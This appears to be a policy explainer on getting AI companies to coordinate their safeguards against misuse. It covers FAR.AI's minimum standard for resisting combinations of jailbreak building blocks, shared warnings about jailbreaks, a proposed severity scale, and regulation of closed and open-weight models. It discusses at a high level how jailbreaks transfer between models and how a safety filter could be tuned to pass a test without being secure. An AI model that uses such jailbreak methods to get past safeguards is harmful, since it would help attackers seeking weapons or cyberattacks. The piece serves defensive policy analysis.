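Safeguards prevent more harm when several companies adopt them. Suppose there are only two models, both equally helpful to attackers, and every blocked attacker switches to the other. A safeguard then prevents no harm unless both models have it, in which case it prevents all of it. If attackers can also use an open-weight model that helps them half as much, guarding the two closed models prevents half the harm. A company deciding alone might conclude that a strict safeguard would annoy its customers for little benefit, even if the companies together could prevent a great deal of harm.

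One remedy is a shared minimum standard. FAR.AI's standard requires a model to resist all known or easily found combinations of its building blocks when someone seeks help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Companies could meet it with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly. Meeting it would still take work, since Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of improvements to layered safeguards.

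A developer might train a filter to pass the test but leave it vulnerable to a method that isn't on the list, as with other tests based on known techniques. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, which makes them hard to memorise, and FAR.AI plans to update the list. FAR.AI also says that passing does not prove a model secure. The first version does not cover fraud.

Companies can also warn each other about jailbreaks and attackers. Timm and colleagues found that some building blocks helped in every domain on both Grok and Gemini, so a warning about one model may help the developer of another. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks. The rating's criteria resemble those of the scale Anthropic began drafting after the dispute over Fable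 5. A shared scale could help companies decide which warnings are urgent.

Sharing details of banned accounts between companies might stop an attacker from signing up with a competitor, but it would also spread false accusations. A security tester whom one company banned by mistake could lose access to the other companies' models too. Warnings between companies also do little about models that attackers run themselves.

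Standards and warnings depend on companies choosing to take part. Governments could buy only AI systems that meet a minimum standard, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests, or require the standard by law. A law can bind companies that would not volunteer, but it has to cover enough of the models attackers could switch to. The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 applied to one company, and according to Anthropic, several other models could find the same software flaws.

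For open-weight models, a law would have to apply before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Even then, people could download models released in other countries. Delaying a release also hurts legitimate users. AISI notes that open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and do safety research that requires access to the weights.

Some defences work whichever model the attacker uses. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. If a company closes an exposed service or cancels a forgotten password, an attacker can't use it, whether they have a closed model, an open one or no AI.
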